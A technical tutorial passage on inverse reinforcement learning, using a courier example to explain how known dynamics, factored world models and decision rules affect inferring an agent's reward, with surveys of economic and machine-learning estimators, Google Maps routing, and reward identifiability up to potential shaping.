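# Inferring an Agent's Goals When Part of Its World Model Is Known

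## What is known and what must be inferred?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and it is the usual way to represent a goal formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Economists use IRL to estimate workers' preferences over jobs, engineers use it to derive rewards for self-driving cars from human driving, and cognitive scientists use the same idea to model how people infer one another's intentions.

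An observer usually knows something about an agent's world before trying to infer its goal. Someone watching a courier make deliveries already knows that she cannot change the weather, that trips sometimes fail, and that she probably cares more about her location than about the colour of the sky. This knowledge is part of a world model, an account of which quantities describe the world and how they change. How much it helps the observer infer the goal depends on which part of the model the observer knows and how the inferred goal will be used.

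### Origins

Researchers studied this problem before it had its current name. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) worked back from an optimal policy and the constraints on a system to the criterion that the policy optimises, and found methods for some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked which costs make a given control law optimal, and studied this for linear systems with quadratic costs. In economics, John Rust (1987) extended Daniel McFadden's statistical models of one-off choices to choices that people make over time, which opened the field of dynamic discrete choice.

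Russell posed the question for machine learning in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Its references include Rust and the economist Thomas Sargent, so the link to econometrics was there from the start, though the two fields then developed largely apart. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms.

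### The agent and its world

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $s$;
- a set of actions $a$;
- the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by the factor $\gamma^t$;
- the reward $r(s,a)$.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that helps predict the next state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The observer's data consist of states, actions and next states, without rewards. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the problem is inverse because the rewards are missing.

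To infer reward from behaviour, the observer must assume a decision rule that links reward and dynamics to policy. Perfect optimisation, the obvious candidate, fits real data badly because a perfect optimiser always picks the same best action in a given state, barring ties. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that different people in the same observed state typically choose differently, and a model of perfect optimisation with no unobserved factors cannot explain even one such difference.

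The standard repair is the soft-optimal agent, which chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Three equations define it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and continuing in the same way. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, a smoothed version of the highest $Q$ available there. The equations measure reward in units of the agent's noise, so a larger reward means a more consistent agent.

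Economists and computer scientists explain the randomness in an agent's choices differently. Economists assume that the agent optimises perfectly, but that part of its reward is a private shock, fresh at each step, that the observer never sees. The usual IRL model instead gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that when the shocks and the bonus are on matching scales, the two models yield the same policy and the same distribution over everything the observer can record, so no amount of such data could favour one model over the other.

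### The courier

In a small example, a courier's state consists of her place (home or shop) and the weather (dry or wet), which gives four states. She can stay or move. Moving takes her to the other place with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves her where she was, while staying always works. At each step, the weather is dry with probability 0.7, regardless of past weather or her actions. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

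From home, in either weather, the dynamics are:

| Action | home, dry | home, wet | shop, dry | shop, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| move | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

From the shop the same numbers apply with the places swapped.

Suppose that each step she begins at the shop is worth 1 to her, each step she begins at home is worth 0, and nothing else matters. Let $D$ be the value of being at the shop minus the value of being at home. Moving from home then beats staying by $0.9 \times 0.9 \times D = 0.81D$, and the three equations reduce to $0.1D = 1 - 0.81D$. So $D$ is about 1.10, the advantage of moving is about 0.89, and she leaves home with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.89})$, or 0.71. Once at the shop, she stays with the same probability. If the reward is tripled, both probabilities rise to 0.94.

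The observer must run this calculation backwards. The agent's reward function has eight numbers, one for each action in each state, but her policy has only four, the probability of moving in each state. This suggests that behaviour alone will not determine the reward.

### Factored models

An observer who knew only that there are four states and two actions would also have to infer the dynamics. Each of the eight combinations of state and action needs a probability for each of the four next states. These four probabilities must sum to one, so three are free, which gives $8 \times 3 = 24$ free numbers in total.

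A factored model brings the total down. It splits the state into variables and specifies which variables each one depends on. The specification is a dependency graph: an arrow runs from a variable now to a variable at the next step if the first helps to predict the second. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, define the idea formally. The probability of the whole next state is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on a short list of present variables and actions, which they call its scope. For the courier,

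$$P(\text{place}', \text{weather}' \mid \text{place}, \text{weather}, \text{action}) = P(\text{place}' \mid \text{place}, \text{action}) \times P(\text{weather}').$$

The place factor needs one number for each of the four combinations of place and action, and the weather factor needs one number in total. The graph therefore reduces the count from 24 to 5. Reducing it further requires facts about the probabilities themselves. Staying never fails, which removes two numbers, and a move is equally likely to succeed from either place, which removes one more. The two remaining numbers are 0.9 and 0.7.

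Weather in this example is an exogenous variable, one whose next value may depend on its own past but not on the agent's actions or the other variables. The courier's weather does not depend even on its own past. If wet days tended to follow wet days, the weather would still be exogenous, but the graph would have one more arrow and the count would rise by one number. An exogenous event can also change a variable that is not exogenous. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot whose user receives mail at random times, regardless of where the robot is. The arrival of mail is an exogenous event, but whether mail is waiting in the box is not an exogenous variable, because the robot can pick the mail up.

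In larger worlds, a factored model needs far fewer parameters than a full table. The office robot's world has six variables and 400 states, so a full table for a single action has 160,000 entries. If the robot only circles the corridor, no variable affects any other and 66 parameters are enough. If it also delivers coffee, whether it still holds the coffee depends on where it is, and the number rises to 118. Osband and Van Roy describe a production line in which each machine affects only its direct neighbours. With ten machines of three states each, an unrestricted table for one action has about 3.5 billion free parameters, while the factored one has 468.

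Both works pursue these savings for planning and learning, where the agent knows its reward or receives it as it acts. A compact world model is less helpful to an observer who never sees the reward. The courier's dynamics have shrunk from 24 unknowns to 2, but her reward still has 8.

### What the observer may know beforehand

Prior knowledge comes in several pieces, and an observer can hold some without the others.

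- The variables and the actions: that place and weather are enough to describe the courier's world, and that staying and moving are the things she can do. Most work on IRL assumes this much without comment. The essay *IRL in General Environments* raises the objection that typical algorithms take a finite-state Markov world for granted, and that they often leave open how raw observations become a record of human actions.
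- The dependency graph, possibly without any of the numbers. An engineer can know which machines on a line touch each other long before measuring how often each one jams.
- The dynamics of some variables. Weather records may give the 0.7 while the success rate of a move remains unknown.
- The features of the reward. If the observer knows that the courier cares only about being at the shop and about not travelling in the wet, the reward is a weighted sum of two known quantities, and two weights replace eight numbers. Economists often use a different kind of reward knowledge, an anchor action whose reward they take as known in every state, for instance that doing nothing pays zero.
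- The decision rule, such as soft optimality. The discount usually comes with it: Rawat and Rust report that researchers often treat it as known, though some estimate it.

The courier's choices depend on the dynamics she believes in, which may differ from the actual dynamics of the streets. Observers also usually assume, without saying so, that the two agree. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) partly relaxes it. In that paper, the agent knows the basic structure of its task but not the parameters, and the observer infers the agent's beliefs about them. The paper tests this approach on simulated agents doing a task that neuroscientists use, catching fireflies in virtual reality.

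Researchers must fix something in advance to infer the rest, but the unknown part doesn't have to be the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who took the reward as given, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believe about how each serve direction affects their chances. Even then, they had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

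A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Rewards are usually considered identifiable if they are unique up to an added constant, because adding the same number to every reward changes the value of every action equally and does not change the policy.

### Three ways to match the truth

"The learned model matches the true one" can mean three things:

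1. The model predicts what the agent does in the environment where the observer watched it.
2. The model predicts what the agent would do if the environment changed.
3. The model contains the agent's true reward.

Predicting behaviour in the original environment is the easiest task, and it requires no understanding of goals. An observer only has to tabulate how often the courier moves in each state, which machine-learning researchers call imitation learning. A fitted reward can contain no more information than this table. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the courier at home, the rewards would be about −0.34 for moving and −1.23 for staying. A soft-optimal agent with this reward reproduces her policy exactly.

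Suppose the road is now closed, so that no move ever succeeds. The real courier has nothing to gain from either action, and a soft-optimal agent in that position picks each half the time. The logarithmic reward fit the courier's behavior perfectly before the closure, but it still yields 0.71, which is now wrong, because under it every state has the same value and the dynamics don't affect the calculation.

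Economists estimate preferences mainly to predict how people will behave when conditions change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over the years, so researchers could not observe the effect of a lower rate directly in past data. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market would respond to untried rates.

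AI developers face the same problem whenever a system leaves the setting it was trained in. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is learned from city traffic. If the learning procedure has mixed the drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city and fail on rural roads. They also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy from an imitation method failed completely, while an agent that optimised a reward designed to carry over to new dynamics learned to crawl. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) makes carrying over to new tasks part of the problem. An agent acts for a human across a sequence of tasks, and the aim is to minimise the number of tasks in which it surprises the human by choosing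 worse than the human would have.

Knowing the true reward requires even more, as the added constant shows. Subtracting 100 from each of the courier's rewards does not change her behavior on any roads. But if she can also resign for good at a payoff of zero, she almost never does so under the original rewards and resigns at once under the reduced ones. A model with the wrong constant can therefore predict her behavior correctly on any new roads and still fail when she gains a new action. It will also mislead anyone who uses it to judge whether the job is good for her.

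An AI system that optimises a learned reward on someone's behalf is likely to meet that kind of change, because it may be able to take actions that the human never could. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that reinforcement learning agents are indifferent to whatever the reward function leaves out. They argue that people leave out a great deal because the world already satisfies many of their preferences, and those are easy to forget. Designers usually cannot list in advance every situation the system will face, so they cannot settle for good predictions across such a list. This is the case for aiming at the true reward, even though it is the hardest of the three to obtain. The aim presupposes that a true reward exists, which is so by construction for a simulated agent but is a modelling assumption for a person.

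## How does a learner infer a goal when the dynamics are known?

Suppose the observer knows the courier's dynamics, her discount and her decision rule, and lacks only her reward. Most methods run the three equations of the soft-optimal agent backwards by trial and error:

1. Propose a reward, usually by choosing weights for a few known features.
2. Plan, which means finding the $Q$ and $V$ that fit together under that reward. The condition they must satisfy is the soft Bellman equation.
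3. Read the policy off $Q$.
4. Score the observed actions by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives them. The total is the log-likelihood.
5. Revise the reward and plan again, until the score stops improving.

Planning is itself a loop. The learner starts with any guess for $V$, such as zero everywhere, computes $Q$ from it, computes a new $V$ from $Q$, and repeats. Kang proves that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor. Shrinking the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 passes when the discount factor is 0.9, but can take about 460 when it is 0.99.

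Say the observer knows that the courier cares only about being at the shop, but not how much. One number $w$ is then unknown, the reward for each step she begins there. Solving the equations gives her log-odds of moving from home (the logarithm of the probability of moving divided by the probability of staying) as $0.89w$. The observer has watched 100 decisions at home, and in 71 of them she moved. Three proposals score as follows:

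| Proposed $w$ | Probability of moving | Log-likelihood of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −69.3 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −60.2 |
| 3 | 0.94 | −84.1 |

A finer search would give 1.01. Economists call this procedure the nested fixed point algorithm because the planning loop runs inside the search over rewards. John Rust introduced it in 1987.

Most of the computation goes into planning. According to Rawat and Rust, the computation for one planning pass scales with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, unless the dynamics have special structure. The learner runs a full set of passes for every proposed reward. Oğuz and Bray (2026) point out in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that Rust's algorithm also solves one more system of equations per reward parameter to find out which revision would improve the score.

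Some of this work is avoidable even in the courier's case. Her policy depends only on the difference in value between the shop and home. With $w = 1$, successive passes estimate that difference as 1, 1.09 and 1.098, approaching 1.099. Each pass multiplies the error in the difference by 0.09, but the error in the values themselves by 0.9. Bray's (2019) estimator exploits the same effect by subtracting the average value at each pass. Oğuz and Bray note that the gain depends on the agent's starting point eventually ceasing to affect where it goes.

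### A posterior over goals

A Bayesian learner gives each candidate goal a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that goal. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Unlike a single best reward, the posterior shows how much doubt remains about the goal.

A courier is at home, and her goal is to be either at the shop or at home. The learner initially considers the two goals equally likely. The courier plans only one step ahead, and being in her preferred place at that step is worth 2, measured in units of the noise in her choices. If she wants to be at the shop, moving is better than staying by $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 1.62$, the discount times the chance that the move succeeds times the reward. If she wants to be at home, moving is worse by the same amount. She therefore chooses to move with probability 0.83 if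 her goal is the shop and 0.17 if it is home.

When she moves, the posterior probability that her goal is the shop rises from 50 to about 83 per cent. If the move fails and she tries again from home, it rises to about 96 per cent. When the dynamics are known, the observer learns about her goal only from her choices. A move fails one time in ten whatever she wants, so the probability of failure cancels and the failure itself doesn't change the posterior.

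If the courier plans over her whole future, the log-odds rise only slightly, from 1.62 to 1.78, and the posterior becomes 86 per cent after one move and 97 after two. The prior matters more. With log-odds of 1.62, an observer who began at 10 per cent for the shop would reach only 36 per cent after one move and 74 after two.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed inverse planning of this kind as an account of how people understand one another's actions. As Rawat and Rust describe the account, an observer infers someone's hidden mental states by running a model of that person's planning in reverse. The method takes little computation when the list of goals is short, because the learner can plan once for each goal in advance and then do one multiplication per goal for every new action.

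However, the list of goals must contain the right one. Suppose the courier has no goal and picks each action half the time. Each decision at home then moves the log-odds up or down by 1.62 at random, and after 25 decisions the log-odds will typically be about 8 units from zero. The learner would then be more than 99.9 per cent confident in a goal she does not have. Adding "no particular goal" to the list fixes this case.

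Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, puts the prior on reward functions instead of on a list of goals. No one can enumerate all reward functions, so the learner samples them. It moves from one to another, planning afresh for each proposal and accepting or rejecting it so that the learner spends more time at more probable reward functions. The choice of prior affects which reward the learner infers. A maximum-margin algorithm of Ng and Russell looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a clear gap. Rawat and Rust report that this algorithm selects the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, so the algorithm implicitly assumes sparse rewards.

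Ramachandran and Amir's agent also differs slightly from the soft-optimal one, because it chooses noisily now but values the future as if all its later choices will be perfect. Suppose a traveller at a junction can turn left, onto a single road to the destination, or right, to a second junction from which two roads reach it. All three routes are equally good. Ramachandran and Amir's agent values both turns equally, so it takes the three routes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A soft-optimal agent that does not discount the future adds $\log 2$ to the value of turning right because of the extra option there, so it takes each route with probability 1/3.

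Rawat and Rust treat the uneven split as a defect, which they call label bias. Equal thirds may not be right either, because a real traveller may regard the two right-hand routes as one if they differ only in their last hundred metres. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, that independent shocks on each road restrict how the modelled traveller substitutes between routes. Economists have built versions of the model with correlated shocks to loosen this restriction.

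### Matching features

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and refined in 2010, derives the soft-optimal agent from a different starting point. The learner first computes the agent's feature counts, the discounted number of times each feature occurs along the observed paths. Many policies would produce the same counts on average, so the learner picks the one whose choices are most random, as measured by entropy. This avoids assuming more structure in the behaviour than the counts require.

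The solution is a soft-optimal policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the feature-matching constraints. The softmax rule can therefore reflect the observer's caution in making assumptions about the agent, even if the agent's decision process is not random.

The match also yields a simple rule for revising the weights. For a soft-optimal agent, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Add these terms along the observed paths, discounting each step as the agent discounts rewards. Each $Q$ contains the discounted expected value of the next state, and on average this cancels the $V$ subtracted one step later. Only the total reward and the first $V$ survive:

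$$\text{score}(\theta) = \theta \cdot \mu_{\text{obs}} - V_\theta(s_0), \qquad \nabla\,\text{score}(\theta) = \mu_{\text{obs}} - \mu_\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $\mu_{\text{obs}}$ the observed feature counts, $s_0$ the starting state, and $\mu_\theta$ the counts that a soft-optimal agent with weights $\theta$ would produce. If the real agent encounters a feature more often than the modelled agent does, the learner raises that feature's weight. It stops when the counts match. If the reward is linear in the weights, every local maximum of the score is a global maximum, so the search cannot get stuck at weights that don't maximize the score.

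For the courier, the only feature is being at the shop. If she starts from home and makes the preferred choice 71 per cent of the time in both places, she spends 6.32 discounted steps at the shop, out of a conceivable 10. A modelled courier with $w = 0$ spends 4.45 there, so the learner raises $w$; with $w = 3$ the count is 8.32, so the learner lowers it. At $w = 1$, the modelled courier's count differs from the real courier's by only 0.01.

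Each update requires a backward pass and a forward pass, both of which use the known dynamics. The backward pass is the planning step. The forward pass projects the agent's probable positions forward in time to calculate how often the agent meets each feature.

The 2010 refinement, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The original version maximised the entropy of whole paths, part of which comes from the world when outcomes are uncertain. Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the model towards risk. A move that may fail would become more attractive simply because its outcome is hard to predict.

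### Cheaper plans from a factored model

A factored model can reduce the computation needed for planning, most of all when the learner can drop a variable altogether. If the courier's reward doesn't depend on the weather, neither do her values, and the learner can plan over two places instead of four states. The learner can also drop the weather if she likes dry weather equally wherever she is and whatever she does, because the weather then adds the same amount to the value of every available action and doesn't affect her choices.

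If she dislikes travelling in the wet, the reward for moving depends on the weather, so the plan must now cover all four states even though the dynamics are the same. A learner can therefore drop a variable only if it could do so under every reward it intends to try.

Whatever the reward is, a factored model still reduces computation, though more modestly. To value an action, the learner must average $V$ over all possible next states, and a factored model lets it do this one variable at a time. For the production line of ten three-state machines, which has 59,049 states, averaging with the full table takes about 3.5 billion multiplications per action in every pass. Averaging over one machine's next state at a time takes about 5 million, roughly 700 times fewer.

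Yet compact dynamics need not give a compact value function, and $V$ still has 59,049 entries. A jam spreads one machine further down the line at each step, so the value of the whole line soon depends on all ten machines jointly, even though each machine's immediate behaviour depends on at most three. Doubling the line to twenty machines increases the dynamics from 468 parameters to 1,008 and $V$ from 59,049 entries to about 3.5 billion.

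Shared actions cause the same problem. The office robot's coffee and mail deliveries may not affect each other physically, and its reward may just add a bonus for each delivery, but the robot cannot fetch both at once. How much it gains by heading for the mail room depends on whether someone is waiting for coffee, so planning the two deliveries separately would give the wrong answer. Planning can be split into independent problems only if the dynamics, the reward and the available actions can all be split the same way.

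### Google Maps

In a road network, each road leads directly to only a few others, but planning still takes most of the computation when the network is large. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred drivers' route preferences on a worldwide road graph with 200 million states and described the work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. An abstract of the project, titled *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Optimization*, reports 110 million data samples and a model with 360 million parameters.

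In this model, a state is a road segment and an action is a turn. The dynamics are simple, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. Every destination creates a new planning problem, but all of them share one reward, which is a practical reason to infer a reward and not just a policy. A table of policies would need an entry for every combination of road, turn and destination, while a learned reward needs only one number for each turn. Google can compute those numbers in advance, then use an ordinary shortest-path search to find a route when a user asks for one.

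Barnes and colleagues reduced the computation needed for planning in several ways. They merged each road segment that has only one exit with the segment after it. They started each plan from the value of the best route to the destination, which a shortest-path search finds quickly, so planning took fewer passes. They also divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. The learner has to consider every reasonable route between a trip's two ends, which rules out regions smaller than a metropolitan area, according to Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*.

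In their main new algorithm, the modelled driver chooses probabilistically for the first $H$ turns, favouring better routes, and then follows the single best route. With $H$ unlimited, this is maximum-entropy IRL. With $H = 1$, it is Ramachandran and Amir's agent, whose current choice is noisy but whose later choices are perfect. With $H = 0$, it is an older margin method that needs only shortest-path searches. A larger $H$ copes better with noisy drivers but takes more computation.

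Barnes and colleagues report that the learned reward predicted the exact route drivers took on 49.6 per cent of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8 per cent for a method that minimises estimated travel time plus hand-designed penalties. This is a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For two-wheelers, which lacked worldwide data, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent.

Better planning accounts for only part of this. In tests on a smaller set of cities, the flexibility of the reward mattered at least as much. With the richest form of reward, the shortest-path planner matched 46.8 per cent of car trips, full maximum-entropy planning matched 50.1 per cent, and the adjustable planner matched 50.3 per cent. When the reward was a plain weighted sum of features, the adjustable planner matched only 45.5 per cent.

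All these figures measure how well the model predicts behaviour on the roads where the drivers were observed, which is the easiest of the three kinds of match. Tran and colleagues find that travel modelling as a whole has so far produced little evidence on the harder kinds, either from actual interventions or from transfer to new networks.

### Planning once instead of every time

Google's engineers reduced the computation needed for each plan, while economists have mostly tried to plan less often. The idea goes back to Hotz and Miller (1993), who noticed that the policy can be estimated directly from the record of the agent's behavior. Their two-step estimator first tabulates how often the agent takes each action in each state. It then computes the future reward the agent can expect if it continues to act this way. Because the policy is now fixed, this requires only solving a system of linear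 equations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner has to solve this system only once for each feature and once for the private shocks.

In the table, the important entry for the courier is her 71 per cent probability of moving when she is at home. With the policy fixed, moving from home instead of staying brings 0.89 more discounted steps at the shop. The correction for private shocks cancels because her choices are equally predictable in both places. Her log-odds of moving are therefore $0.89w$. The observed log-odds are $\log(0.71/0.29)$, or 0.895, so $w$ is 1.01. The nested loop needed a search to find the same value.

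The two-step method is sensitive to thin data. If the observer saw the courier in some state only twice and she stayed both times, the estimated probability of moving is zero and its logarithm is negative infinity. Smaller errors in the policy table also carry over to the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) largely fixed this by using the estimated reward to compute a better policy table, estimating the reward again from that table, and repeating. Rawat and Rust report that when this process converges, it reaches the same estimate as the nested method in less time. Kang also objects that the two-step method needs accurate dynamics everywhere, a requirement that is met when the dynamics really are known.

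Oğuz and Bray call it incorrect to describe two-step methods as free of nested planning, as economists often do. The learner can solve the linear system independently of the reward weights only if the reward is linear in them. If the reward is a neural network, the learner must solve a new system each time the network changes, even though the policy table stays fixed.

Their own estimator removes this restriction. It uses the fact that the log-odds of the observed actions should equal differences in $Q$, which are linear in the value function. The learner checks this equality on random weighted sums of the states, slightly more of them than the reward has parameters, rather than in each state separately. For each sum, it uses the dynamics and the observed policy to compute in advance a multiplier for each state's reward. In the courier's case, the value of the shop minus the value of home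 is 1.099 times the difference between their rewards, whatever those rewards are. With such multipliers, the learner can test a new reward using only multiplication and addition.

Oğuz and Bray report from their own measurements that this cuts the time between network updates from hours to seconds. When the reward is a neural network and the score can have false peaks, it is prudent to start the search from many different points. They found that starting from 1,000 points takes only 7.7 times as long as starting from one, whereas with a conventional estimator it would take 1,000 times as long. The method still has to solve at least one system of equations per parameter at the outset, each as large as the number of states, so it suits problems with a complicated reward and a manageable state space.

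Other recent methods use approximate plans. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) replaces the exact solution in each round with a fixed number of passes, so the plan and the estimated reward improve together. The method is designed for data from agents of several unobserved types.

If there are too many states to list, the learner can't compute even one exact plan. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate the long-run quantities in the two-step method directly from observed transitions. They use a reinforcement learning technique that adjusts the value of each state towards the value of the state that followed it. Kang gives a small example of how this can fail. Two states have a true value of zero, and the learner represents their values as $\theta$ and $2\theta$. The first state always leads to the second, and 99 per cent of the data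 come from the first. With a discount of 0.99, the learner adjusts the first state's value from $\theta$ towards $1.98\theta$. Raising $\theta$ also raises the target, so the estimate grows without limit. Adusumilli and Eckardt's second method is based on a common remedy, holding the target fixed during each round of fitting, but in this example the estimate still grows by a factor of about 1.94 per round.

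Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) avoid that problem by dropping the separate planning step. Their method trains one neural network to represent $Q$ and another to represent the expected value of the next state. The networks are trained together to predict the observed actions, with a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation. The learner then recovers the reward by subtracting the second network's discounted output from the first network's output. Rawat and Rust describe the method's convergence guarantee as the first for methods of this type. The guarantee assumes that the networks can represent the true functions, and the method also needs an anchor action whose reward is known in advance.

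## Which goals remain indistinguishable when everything else is known?

In the examples so far, the observer knew that the courier cares only about being at the shop, so only one number was unknown. Suppose the observer no longer knows this but still knows everything else, including the dynamics, the discount factor, the decision rule and, from a very long record, the courier's exact policy. Eight rewards are now unknown, and infinitely many sets of eight numbers fit the courier's behaviour perfectly.

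Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of them with one formula. Writing out $Q$ in the soft-optimal rule $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

By their Theorem 1, $v$ can be any function of the state. For each choice of $v$, exactly one reward makes a soft-optimal agent follow the observed policy and have $v$ as its value function.

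To prove this, we choose any $v$, compute the reward from the formula, and substitute both into the planning equations, which gives $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Summing $e^{Q}$ over the actions gives $e^{v(s)}$, because the action probabilities sum to one. The value of each state is therefore $v(s)$, and the policy is the observed one. No other value function satisfies the equations for that reward, since planning converges to a single answer.

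This agrees with the earlier count of eight rewards and four policy numbers for the courier, and that count generalises. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards but only $n(k-1)$ free numbers in the policy, so $n$ numbers remain undetermined, one for each state. One of the courier's four undetermined numbers is the familiar added constant. Giving her more actions wouldn't help, because with five actions there would be 20 rewards and 16 policy numbers, which still leaves 4 undetermined.

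The ambiguity arises because an agent may favor an action for its immediate reward or for the later rewards it leads to, and we can infer only their sum from a single policy. The logarithmic reward discussed earlier is the extreme case, where $v$ is zero everywhere and the agent acts on immediate rewards alone. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume this kind of myopic agent.

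Behaviour does identify the difference in reward between two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The value terms cancel, so the log-odds between the actions equal that difference. For example, if the courier could set out on foot or by bicycle with the same chance of arriving, we could infer from her choices exactly how much she prefers cycling.

### Shaping the courier's reward

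Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a potential shaping. Shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, then adds the discounted expected potential of the next state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. This lowers the value of each state by $\Phi(s)$ and leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose the shop has a potential of 1 and home has a potential of 0. At home, shaping adds nothing to the reward for staying and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ to the reward for moving. At the shop, it adds $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ for staying and $0.9 \times 0.1 - 1 = -0.91$ for moving. She still leaves home with probability 0.71, because the shop's advantage in value over home falls from 1.10 to 0.10, which cancels the change in rewards. The shaped reward nevertheless seems to describe a different person, one who enjoys setting out for the shop and dislikes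 leaving it.

They cancel only under the dynamics used in the calculation. The table shows the predictions derived from four rewards that fit the original record perfectly, for cases where moves succeed less often or never.

| Reward | At home (stay, move) | At shop (stay, move) | Leaves home: moves succeed 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Potential of 1 at shop | 0, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
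| Logarithmic | −1.23, −0.34 | −0.34, −1.23 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Potential of −100 at shop | 0, −81 | 11, 92 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

When moves succeed 60 per cent of the time, a potential of 1 causes only a small error, with a predicted probability of 70.8 per cent instead of the correct 69.9. But the potential can be any size. With a potential of −100, the learned reward is −81 for setting out for the shop and 92 for setting out from it. At the same success rate, this reward predicts that the courier will avoid the shop almost entirely.

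Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a theorem that seems to contradict the table. As Cao and colleagues summarise it, shaping leaves the optimal policies of any Markov decision process unchanged, whatever its dynamics. This is because each step's bonus adds the discounted potential of the state the agent reaches, and the next step's bonus subtracts the same amount. Over a whole life, only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't affect that.

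The theorem concerns a bonus that depends on where the agent lands. If moves start to fail more often, the average bonus for setting out from home automatically drops from 0.81 to 0.54, and the prediction is correct again. In the table, 0.81 is a fixed reward for setting out, with the old success rate built into it. A learner who fits one number to each state and action can't tell how much of that number comes from a bonus that depends on where the agent lands. Letting the learned reward depend on the next state doesn't help, because in a fixed environment only its average over next states affects behaviour. A new discount factor makes even the landing bonus wrong, because the bonus was calculated with the old discount factor.

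### A second environment

If the courier keeps the same reward while her world changes, the observer can separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. Consider the example with the two places but no weather. The weather is left out because Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method fails when there is a variable the agent cannot influence, however many environments the observer sees. The observer records the courier's policy when moves succeed 90 per cent of the time and again when they succeed 60 per cent of the time. Her log-odds of making the preferred choice are 0.890 and 0.844 respectively.

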